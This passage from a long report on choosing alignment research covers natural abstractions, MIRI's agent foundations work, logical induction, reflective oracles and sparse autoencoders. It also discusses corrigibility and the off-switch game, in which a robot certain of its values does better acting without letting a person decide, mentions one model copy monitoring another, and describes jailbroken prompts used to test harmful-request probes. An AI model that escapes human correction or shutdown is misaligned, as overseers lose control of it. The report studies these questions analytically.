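- **Mediation:** once the observer knows it, one part of the gas reveals nothing more about a distant part.

A quantity that meets both conditions is a natural latent, and it captures all the information that travels between the parts. From this a researcher can learn which information matters at a distance, but much less about how a mind would represent that information or about the laws that connect such quantities. In 2025 Wentworth therefore focused mainly on finding the next "foothold", and he wrote that he did not yet know what it would look like. One route is to study physical systems directly. The other, which he understands less well, is to train different networks on real-world data, see which representations they share, and work backwards to the structure of the world.

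So abstraction remained a good choice after the plan changed, as it should if the method works. This is some evidence for the method, though Wentworth is judging his own work and the change was moderate, since aiming for corrigibility and aiming for human values both require finding the right concept inside an AI. The method has also given him little help in choosing which part of abstraction to work on next.

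Wentworth also proposes checking whether researchers who start from different programmes gradually arrive at the same bottleneck, as they should if it is robust. By 2022 he saw two well-known alignment theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, doing so. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online overview of safety research, lists related results by several other people, including the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that different networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways. But the entry puts the number of full-time researchers at between one and ten. At the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that alignment researchers would soon settle on a shared approach, and expected to do more of the work with a narrower group. The people who did converge also read each other's work, so their convergence is not independent evidence.

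A more serious difficulty is Wentworth's choice of which plans to count. He says that abstraction is where "not-otherwise-doomed" plans get stuck, and he thinks half a dozen common ideas that don't seem to need abstraction are doomed for other reasons. He may be right, but if he is wrong about even two or three of them, abstraction is a bottleneck for the plans he likes and not for alignment in general. Anyone who uses the method should count separately what the rejected plans need, so that others can see how much the result depends on rejecting them.

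### Models that cost more at first

Wentworth has another reason to expect understanding to be reusable. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* he compares two ways to solve a maze. One is to try a path and turn back at dead ends. The other is to look first for a long chain of walls with a single gap, because any route from one side to the other must go through that gap. Finding the chain takes extra time, but it helps with every later route through the same maze, wherever that route starts and ends.

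He calls an account of a system's internal structure a gears-level model and contrasts it with black-box methods, which adjust the inputs and keep whatever works. In one experiment, groups moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings but hardly improved at predicting how other settings would perform. If the ramp had changed, the groups might have had to start again, even though the physics of the wheel would have stayed the same.

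If the model takes *C* extra minutes to build and saves *s* minutes each time someone uses it, it breaks even after *C*/*s* uses. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to find the chain of walls, and knowing it cuts each search from 10 minutes to 4. The model then breaks even after five routes. If someone rebuilds the maze after three, finding the chain will have taken 12 minutes more than it saved.

In alignment, a new kind of AI could make earlier findings obsolete. Wentworth studies patterns in the physical world more than the details of current networks partly because he worries that findings about today's networks will not carry over to future ones, whereas the physics of a gas will be the same whatever system learns about it. The choice of research also depends on how much time is left. Wentworth notes that a start-up with six months of money should use black-box methods, while a thousand-year-old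 vampire would care only about lasting knowledge. A researcher who expects human-level AI within five years is closer to the start-up.

If automated researchers make trial and error very quick and easy, a causal model saves less work each time it is used, so it must be used more times to make up for the work of building it. It keeps its advantage where trial and error is dangerous or there is nothing to measure, as with a system that can deceive its testers.

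Wentworth admits that gears-level models often take too much work to build. In *When Gears Go Wrong*, mr-hire mostly agrees with him about their value but thinks people should question more often whether they are worth the effort. A crude model can also be reusable. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. It takes ten minutes to learn and leaves out nearly everything about how real people decide, but it still helps people make sense of price wars and arms races.

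### The technical criticism

A well-chosen subproblem can still produce weak results. Nate Soares of MIRI had hoped for a theory much like Wentworth's before he studied Wentworth's version, so he did not object to the choice of topic, but the mathematics disappointed him.

One theorem concerns the information that survives indefinitely when random variables in an infinite collection are repeatedly redrawn, one at a time, given the values of all the others. Wentworth claimed that, given this information, variables far enough along any sequence reveal nothing more about the rest of the system. Soares did not doubt this, but objected that the theorem needs infinitely many variables, while the world contains only finitely many windows or trees. He also constructed a case in which the infinite result differs from the value that finite systems approach as they grow, so the theorem may not hold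 even roughly for large finite systems.

Soares's other main objection concerns a theorem about summaries. Under the theorem, if a short summary captures everything the observations reveal about some underlying quantity, the probabilities have a simple mathematical form. Soares thought this assumed that short summaries exist, when what needed explaining was why they so often do. Wentworth agreed that this was a "great big gap" he had not paid enough attention to.

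Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results and then criticised the programme as a whole. Wentworth accepted much of what they said:

- He agreed that the theorems dealt with infinite limits. He later said that natural latents had basically solved the problem of approximation.
- He agreed that the results did not explain how a mind encodes an abstraction. This was still an open problem for him at the end of 2025.
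- He agreed that several key claims lacked theoretical support, and that he had been overexcited when he made one of them.
- He disagreed that the definitions depend too much on how one chooses the variables, because physical causes act locally and this gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. The critics replied that physicists also describe a set of particles by their centre of mass and the distances from it, which is reasonable but not local in his sense.

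Jenner and colleagues also worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. He answered that he was still working out details, and that it is hard to know whether an experiment on those details measures the right thing. In late 2023 he and his collaborator David Lorell attempted a practical application, an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for example to move one person's head. They worked on it for three or four months, but it did not work well. They later decided that the attempt was a major mistake, mainly because they learned so little from its failure.

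Their doubt about the word "bottleneck" matters more for the question of foresight. They found it plausible that abstraction is important for a mathematical account of human values, but were less sure that it is necessary, or even a good place to start. Wentworth replied that outsiders should not expect this to be clear, because people see why they need a theory of abstraction only after failing at the problem for a long time. He may be right, but then other researchers have to take the method's most important input, the list of what each plan needs, largely on trust.

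A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* accepts that natural abstractions exist but doubts that they include the concepts that matter most. Concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different design might not form them on its own. The commenter also thinks Wentworth has jumped from a few examples to a very general theory, when he should have studied many particular concepts first. If these objections are right, a correct theory of abstraction could still be reused, but in fewer of the plans on Wentworth's list.

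### Newton, Darwin and curiosity

Ngo's objection applies to any attempt to plan for usefulness. In his December 2025 comment on Google DeepMind's post, he argues that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then doing so before they had the theory, then considering only plans that would work within ten years. He calls this the provocative version of his claim. The milder version is that constant attention to impact steers researchers away from the open-ended curiosity that often leads to important science. The objection is part of a wider complaint about researchers who settle for marginal improvements.

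Curiosity led Newton and Darwin to discoveries, but it also led Newton to spend years on alchemy and biblical chronology, which produced far less. A funder cannot learn from these two successes how many curious people to support to get one discovery, or whether the same people would have discovered less with a practical aim in mind.

Google DeepMind's researchers had already replied to a similar objection in an appendix to their post. They describe the choice as one between exploring options of unknown value and exploiting an option that already looks good. A researcher can pursue a difficult idea for months and either succeed or waste the time. They think identifying a great idea is harder than persevering with one. They recommend that a researcher check her progress after about two weeks and continue only if she actively decides to. She can also try another approach to the same problem.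 They accept that some work, such as designing a new kind of network, needs longer.

This answers Ngo only if two weeks, or even two months, is long enough to tell a great idea from a bad one. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* about twenty years after he first wrote down the idea of natural selection. He would probably have passed most of the checks, because he kept finding facts that the theory explained. But a researcher who has no theory yet may have nothing to report at a check, and Ngo worries most about this stage.

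Google DeepMind also describes work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic that partly supports Ngo. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that corresponds to it, and only then asked whether they could use it to make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind thinks the researchers might have found nothing useful if they had started with a measurable task. But it attributes the team's success partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models that almost nobody else had examined. Most researchers lack at least the early access.

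Ngo and Wentworth disagree less than they seem to. Researchers can sometimes tell that a result will have many uses without knowing what they are. In the seventeenth century, people who wanted to aim cannon, predict tides or calculate planets' positions all needed a better account of motion. Someone who had drawn up Wentworth's table then might have chosen to work on mechanics without foreseeing satellites, but it is harder to imagine a table that would have led anyone to natural selection.

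### Evidence from studies of science funding

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense started Project Hindsight to find out whether its research spending had paid off. Teams of scientists and engineers traced the advances that had made 20 weapons systems better than earlier ones, concentrating on work done since 1945. Sherwin and Isenson, who reported the results in *Science* in 1967, counted about 700 advances and classed 91% of them as technology and 9% as science. Science not directed towards a practical need accounted for only 0.3% of the advances.

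A year later the IIT Research Institute published a study for the National Science Foundation, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, known as TRACES. TRACES followed the origins of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video recorder, back over several decades. It attributed about 70% of the key events to research with no practical mission, 20% to mission-oriented research and 10% to development. The research with no practical mission peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

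Much of the difference comes from how far back the two groups looked. The Hindsight teams mostly left out the older physics on which every weapon relied, while the TRACES researchers deliberately included such work. Both groups also had to judge what counted as a separate advance. Each study's findings suited its sponsor, since the Department of Defense mainly paid for directed research and the National Science Foundation mainly paid for basic science.

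Both groups also started from successes and worked backwards, so neither could tell how often research projects succeed. Suppose one undirected project in 1,000 contributes to an innovation, and one directed project in 50. If there were 70,000 undirected projects and 1,000 directed ones, 70 undirected projects and 20 directed ones would contribute. Someone who looked only at those successes would conclude that undirected research was better, although a directed project was 20 times as likely to contribute.

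Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, estimated how extra research funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) affects patenting by private companies. The NIH consists largely of institutes that each cover certain diseases or organs. Its rules for ranking applications sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to the promise of the work. Azoulay and colleagues used these funding differences to isolate the effect of extra money, and followed the links from grants to scientific papers and from papers to the patents that cite them. An additional $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. More than half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the funders had in mind.

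A patent doesn't guarantee a treatment, many patents never make money, and citations miss some of the ways ideas spread. Still, this is the best of the three studies for judging foresight, because it doesn't depend on picking out famous successes. The NIH's funders were wrong about the particular disease more often than right, as Ngo would expect. But they had aimed at medicine, and companies used the results in medicine. This suggests that people can foresee roughly where a result will be useful much better than they can foresee its specific use, which is about as much foresight as Wentworth's method needs.

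It is less clear how much of this applies to alignment. Drug companies drop treatments that fail in trials. Nobody can yet run the equivalent trial on a system far more capable than people, so a bad result could stay in use for longer. The delay in TRACES is another problem. Ideas spread much faster in machine learning than in 1930s physics, but if undirected research takes even ten years to become useful, most of what starts now will come too late for a researcher who expects human-level AI in five. Such a researcher can still use undirected work finished long ago, as Wentworth does with information theory.

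Medicine also has many researchers and companies that can build on an unexpected result. Perhaps ten people work full-time on natural abstractions, and an outsider has to learn unfamiliar mathematics before using what they find. Other researchers would probably start using the team's examples of known deception within months, because anyone who builds a lie detector needs examples to test it on.

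## Clearer concepts as the reusable result

People can use a clear concept without following the mathematics behind it, and researchers at MIRI built much of their work on this hope. MIRI's first agenda, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, argues that foundational research done today will make aligned systems easier to develop later. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's executive director Nate Soares explained how this was supposed to happen.

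### From Faraday's notes to Maxwell's equations

Soares uses "deconfusion" to mean making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples is infinity: eight plus infinity still seems to be infinity, so subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were as confused about this as Soares was at age ten.

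In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor defined two infinite collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. By this definition, adding eight members to an infinite list doesn't change its size. But taking one infinite collection away from another can leave nothing, eight members or infinitely many, so the subtraction has no single answer, which resolves the puzzle. Soares could think clearly about infinity at 20, without Cantor's talent, because others had worked out the concepts and passed them on.

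Soares also describes how Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects using an intuition that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed that intuition in mathematics, in three lines by Soares's count. Physicists could then build on Faraday's ideas without reading his notes.

The history is messier than this. Maxwell published about twenty equations in the 1860s, and Oliver Heaviside condensed them into roughly their modern form some twenty years later. Engineers were already building telegraphs with a much cruder understanding. They can manage with confused concepts if they get a second attempt, as they did with the transatlantic cable. The first one failed within weeks in 1858, after its electrician applied far too high a voltage, but a working one followed eight years later.

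Soares agrees that people could build very capable AI without understanding it, and this worries him. Evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence by selecting for the spread of genes, yet people now use birth control. He fears that developers who find a capable system by trial and error will likewise end up with one whose goals differ from the ones they trained it for, and that they might not get a second attempt.

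### An unobstructed view

Deconfusion supports the case for reuse because it is meant to help developers whose designs nobody can yet predict. According to Soares, MIRI aimed to give future developers "an unobstructed view of the problem", though solving the problems MIRI worked on wouldn't directly tell anyone how to build an aligned system. He refers to a story by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky in which people try to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newtonian mechanics, both of which they need for any rocket they build.

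Soares couldn't say exactly what it means for a system to reason about the real world, though some dangers seem to arise only when a system does. A program that plays Go reasons only about the board, so nobody expects it to take over the world. A clear answer might let a developer check for real-world reasoning in a neural network or in some quite different kind of system.

For this to work, somebody has to turn the researchers' intuitions into something other people can learn. Soares compared most of MIRI's work in 2018 to Faraday's notes and didn't think outsiders would get much from it yet. MIRI had also stopped publishing most new results by default, which limited reuse further.

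### Four arguments for the same research

Supporters of MIRI's mathematical work on agency, which this report calls agent foundations, expect quite different things from it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments for the work.

| Argument | What the research should provide | Who has made the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some help with some safety topics | Wei Dai, about decision theory |
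| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about minds and agency, with or without an exact theory | Several people at MIRI |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one AI system that people understand well | Abram Demski of MIRI, who expects that people will be able to do this |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI system will do | John Wentworth |

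For precise specification, the theory has to work for only one system, which its developers can design to fit the theory. Prediction requires a theory that works for every system, including a neural network that a company trained without regard for the theory. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who claimed to be aiming for prediction, although some critics wrote as if MIRI were.

Incidental utility is the easiest of the four to defend because it requires only that the research has some value. Dai argues that decision theory can help people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures in AI systems. He would be right if it helped with even one such failure. But this doesn't show that decision theory is more useful than other work, and nearly every kind of safety research could pass the same test. The team of five has a mathematician who could spend her two years on agent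 foundations or on better statistics for the lie detector. She needs to know which would help more, and incidental utility is only a reason to think that agent foundations would help at all.

The other three arguments do set a priority. As Rice and Manheim present them, each implies that this is the most important kind of alignment research and that systems smarter than people cannot be aligned without it. All three therefore depend on the claim that research on machine learning systems is unlikely to succeed by itself.

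Arguments for reuse can easily shrink to incidental utility if nobody estimates how much a concept would help in each scenario.

### Objections to the four arguments

Dai himself objects that the research might do net harm by speeding up AI capabilities, and he cited this as a reason for giving up decision theory. This objection applies even to incidental utility.

Richard Ngo argues against deconfusion research by pointing out that other research also makes people less confused. Experiments on machine learning systems do this, and work in cognitive psychology might too. Supporters therefore have to explain why mathematics is the best way to clarify concepts.

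Rohin Shah objects that too many steps separate an imprecise theory from a safe system. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels on top of it, as they might build a theory of markets on a theory of individual choice, and then macroeconomics on the theory of markets. An insight about agency might have to improve people's understanding of neural networks, then a training method, and then the behaviour of the trained model. If each step has a 60% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 22%. Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for such a chain. Paul Christiano doubts that a precise theory exists, because the details of good reasoning may be messy.

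Yudkowsky had a partial answer to this in 2016. He thought the techniques people could use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that the complicated mathematics around them would not carry over. He compared this with Judea Pearl's work on causation, where the idea of a causal model is much simpler than the theorems about it. If only the simple idea has to survive each step, the chance of success at each step could be well above 60%.

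Another objection is that even a precise theory might not help. Rice and Manheim attribute this objection to Daniel Dewey, who assessed the research in 2017 for Open Philanthropy, one of MIRI's main funders. Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also found few strong advocates for the research among AI researchers, even though outside reviewers seemed to understand MIRI's papers.

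He gave mature research of this kind about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build aligned systems if people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% to allow for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Even so, he wanted the work to continue at roughly its existing scale, because few others were likely to fund it and he wanted people to have a chance to find out if he was wrong.

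Soares replied that he expected the research to help "in a gestalt way" with many known, and perhaps unknown, kinds of failure. For example, a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning might help developers understand the first very capable systems in general, which would make deception and unstable goals easier to address. He also thought Dewey had chosen the wrong precedents. Dewey's main example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which has had little influence on real systems. Soares said this was partly because AIXI combined ideas that researchers were already using. He said the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better guide.

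As evidence, these three have the same weakness as Newton and Darwin. Developers have since built their leading models by training neural networks on human text and feedback, which is much closer to Dewey's alternative than to MIRI's agenda. This supports his doubts about whether the theory would apply, but it doesn't show that his alternative will keep more capable systems safe.

### Logical induction

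One of MIRI's best-known results concerns uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways to be unsure what a computer will print. A person may not know the input and have to go and look. Or she may know the input and the program but not have done the calculation, which might depend on the 87,653rd digit of π. She can resolve this uncertainty just by thinking.

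Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for the second kind. It requires a claim to be at least as probable as any claim that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would reasonably say 10%, but the theory doesn't allow that.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% becomes a price of 30 cents. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

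Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for later and later digits of π. A trader can sell one share for each digit and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents per share. The trader could do this forever, so a reasoner who satisfies the criterion must eventually move the price close to 10 cents, provided there is no quick way to predict the digits.

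The criterion also makes related beliefs consistent. If the reasoner prices "the program prints 0" at 60 cents and "the program prints 1" at 60 cents, a trader can sell it both for $1.20 and pay out at most $1. If the reasoner repeats this mistake for one program after another, the trader's profits grow without limit. To meet the criterion, the reasoner must learn that the two claims exclude each other, even before anyone can run the programs.

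The main theorem, as stated in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), is that for any such process of proving theorems, a computer can generate probabilities that meet the criterion. The algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Each day it admits more traders from a list of all the quick strategies.
2. It limits how much each trader can lose and adds their orders together.
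3. It finds prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, whichever claims turn out to be true. A mathematical result about fixed points guarantees that such prices exist.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that many other properties follow from the criterion. The reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns patterns among mathematical claims long before it could prove the claims one by one. It also learns what its own probabilities are while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference.

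The algorithm has little practical value. It uses its resources inefficiently, has no method for choosing what to think about, and has poor guarantees on how fast it learns. A reasoner could have absurd beliefs for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical". Soares did not consider this a failure, because the work provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. He wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and were "not supposed to".

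### Later use of three MIRI results

Citations are a poor measure of reuse because researchers also cite work for background or contrast. A stricter test is whether later work would have to change if an earlier result were wrong or had never existed.

Reflective oracles pass this test. They address a problem with agents predicting each other. AIXI considers every computable environment and favours the simpler ones, but AIXI itself is not computable. It therefore doesn't consider worlds that contain a second AIXI, so it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict them. Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if the possibilities it considers include the real one.

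A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that can tell an agent whether a given program has more than, say, a 50% chance of printing 1. The programs can consult the oracle too, so a program could ask whether it will itself probably print 1 and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the chance is exactly 50%. The program then prints 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answer. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues at MIRI proved that a single oracle with this property exists for all such programs.

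Ten years later, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, used the result in a theory of agents that learn alongside each other. Most of them work at Google, and one is Hutter, who invented AIXI. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they treat themselves as part of the world. Meulemans and colleagues reuse the definition of a reflective oracle and the proof that one exists. They then show that a predictor covering all programs with access to the oracle is itself one of those programs, which gives their agents the grain of truth they need to predict each other. They describe these results as minimal extensions of earlier work by Fallenstein and others.

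Meulemans and colleagues also designed their own oracle because they saw a drawback in the original. When a program runs forever without printing anything, a reflective oracle can assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. The new oracle leaves that probability unassigned, but all the agents must start with the same prior beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither oracle is better in every respect, so they develop both. They could not have made this comparison without working through the original in detail.

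Meulemans and colleagues use other MIRI work more lightly. They list a result on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code as one of several earlier approaches that theirs generalises. This is closer to citation than to reuse. *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant's essay on agents that are part of their environment, is harder to classify. Meulemans and colleagues cite it for its general outlook, not for a theorem, but their whole theory depends on that outlook, and deconfusion is meant to pass on an outlook.

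This reuse has not yet made any AI system safer. No computer could run either oracle exactly, and Meulemans and colleagues are mainly interested in how agents cooperate. They conclude that two copies of the same agent could rationally cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. This might eventually matter to a company that wants one copy of a model to monitor another. They also suggest that their agents could serve as a simplified model of current AI agents, which also predict their own actions and observations.

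Logical induction has been useful to other theorists too. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University worked with Demski to adapt its approach to decision-making. In their theory, an agent repeatedly tests strategies that are predicted to earn rewards and follows those that earn what was predicted. Because Demski is a MIRI researcher, this only partly counts as use outside MIRI.

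Corrigibility has spread furthest, but mostly as an open problem. MIRI researchers asked how to design an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off even when this interferes with its goals, and did not find a satisfactory answer. Soares counts an early statement of the problem among MIRI's contributions. Dewey noted in 2017 that AI researchers were much more interested in the problem than in the rest of MIRI's mathematics, and that a Berkeley research centre led by Stuart Russell was publishing papers on it.

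In the off-switch game, a result from Russell's group, a robot considers an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to a person. The expected value is 0 whether the robot acts or switches itself off. If it lets the person decide, and she permits the action only when it is good, the expected value is 5, so the robot does best by leaving her in control of the off switch. But a robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by asking, and if the person sometimes makes mistakes, it does better by acting without asking. The game therefore answers MIRI's question only for machines that are suitably unsure of what people want.

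Wentworth's revised plan and the shutdown tests on Gemini and Codex also concern corrigibility. It is hard to say how much of this work depends on MIRI, because people worried about switching off intelligent machines long before MIRI existed. Still, it fits Yudkowsky's other 2016 remark that the main benefit comes from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open".

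### MIRI's judgement of its own research

Soares admitted in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That research sought a new basis for building AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He and Yudkowsky also thought the research was going too slowly to finish before very capable AI arrived. His assessment did not include MIRI's work on agent foundations, which continued.

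MIRI was more positive about some of its public work on agency that year. It highlighted infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one considers. Reflective oracles enlarge the set of possibilities until it includes the truth, whereas infra-Bayesianism is meant to work even when the set leaves the truth out. MIRI valued the theory mainly because it seemed reusable across many different problems.

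In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its new chief executive wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". MIRI had kept its agent foundations team going in 2021 and 2022 but had not tried to expand it. MIRI now hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without one.

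This is a harsh verdict on agent foundations as a route to a full solution, but it depends heavily on timing. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median estimate among most MIRI researchers was that human-level AI was nine years away. Soares argued in 2018 that people can't clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. Ord calls this serial depth. Because of it, nine years could be too short even if every result so far is correct and reusable.

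The concepts may also be useful for MIRI's new purpose. One staff member, Lisa, disagreed with the change and wanted to use MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support safety standards. In 2018 Soares claimed that machine learning researchers began to take AI risk seriously only after its main proponents had become less confused. If he was right, MIRI's most widely reused product may be the basic argument that advanced AI is dangerous, which people can follow without the mathematics. But MIRI also credits ChatGPT's release with changing the public conversation, so it is hard to tell how much clearer concepts contributed.

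### Whether design explains the reuse

MIRI intended its concepts to be useful to developers it could not identify, but the users of reflective oracles turned out to be theorists with almost the same problem as Fallenstein. Game theorists had been discussing the grain of truth since the early 1990s, and Hutter's theory lacked it. The oracles were easy to adopt once someone needed them, because they had a precise definition and a proof that others could extend. Corrigibility instead spread because MIRI had stated the problem without tying it to one kind of AI, so researchers could try their own methods on it.

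Neither case shows that aiming for reuse makes it more likely. Theorists routinely publish definitions and proofs for their colleagues, and people might have used MIRI's in the same way even if MIRI had been interested only in a full solution. Both cases are also among the best-known items on a longer list of MIRI results that Soares gave in 2018, so they are weak evidence of how often such work is reused.

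If the team's mathematician wants other people to use her work, she could choose a problem that a neighbouring field already recognises and state it in a way that doesn't depend on one design. She would also have to accept that the first serious use might come ten years later and have nothing to do with safety.

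## Sparse autoencoders: a general-purpose tool put to the test

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Once somebody had trained an SAE, anyone could try it on a language model, so researchers learned how useful SAEs were much sooner than they did with reflective oracles, which nobody put to serious use for ten years. Interest grew quickly after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give basic SAE research lower priority.

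### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the activations *a* from one layer of the model and computes a strength for each feature:

*z* = σ(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

The decoder rebuilds the activations from these strengths:

*â* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Training sets the weights *W* and the constants *b*. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The function σ removes weak responses. In JumpReLU, the version that Google DeepMind prefers, σ leaves a strength unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

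Training reduces a loss, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give as

loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × (number of features with a non-zero strength)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the SAE has three features: music, with the direction (1, 0), law, with (0, 1), and Paris, with (0.6, 0.8). For some word the activations are (3, 4). The encoder multiplies them by each direction and gets 3 for music, 4 for law and 5 for Paris. If every threshold is 4.5, only Paris remains, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activations exactly. Adding 3 times the music direction to 4 times the law direction would also give (3, 4), but it uses two features. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2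 for those two features and 0.1 for Paris alone, so training favours Paris.

Early SAEs were trained with a penalty on the total strength of the features instead of their number. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard form. In the example, reporting Paris as 4.95 instead of 5 would lower the training loss, because the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise. Newer designs such as JumpReLU largely avoid this distortion.

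Real SAEs are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained some on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. These SAEs rewrote the layer's 2,304 activations using 73,728 features, with roughly 80 to 320 active at a time. The features come without names, so researchers name one by collecting texts that activate it strongly and asking a language model what the texts have in common. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) lists features for the Byzantine Empire, the symptoms of meningitis and the dangers of bleach and ammonia.

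### One tool for many projects

Google DeepMind's researchers adopted SAEs hoping to get a readable description of any activation, which would have made much of interpretability far easier. In the team of five, the researcher who wants a complete account of a model could build it from the features. The colleague who wants a lie detector could look for a feature that represents deception. Someone puzzled by a strange answer could check which features were active when the model wrote it. They could all use the same SAE without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for.

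SAEs therefore seemed likely to help in nearly every scenario in which AI systems are neural networks. But *u* in the expected-value sum includes the chance that a tool works for the people who use it. Researchers mostly measured the reconstruction error for a given number of active features instead.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar data

In Google DeepMind's March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests, including ones that look unlike the training examples. An ordinary linear probe can draw on every activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful SAE features to do this less often.

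The comparison had four steps:

1. They took harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench and harmless ones from another called Alpaca. This gave them 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 similar ones for checking.
2. They added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.
3. For the hard test they used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that the probes had not met in training.
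4. They trained linear probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B and SAE probes on features of the same activations. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind had released in 2024, and they retrained some of them on chat data.

The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar prompts, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. Probes on about 20 features could, and they did almost perfectly on similar prompts. They were distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to do best. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

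They also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered the probe's performance by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had lost information about harmful intent, and a test on familiar data would barely have shown the loss.

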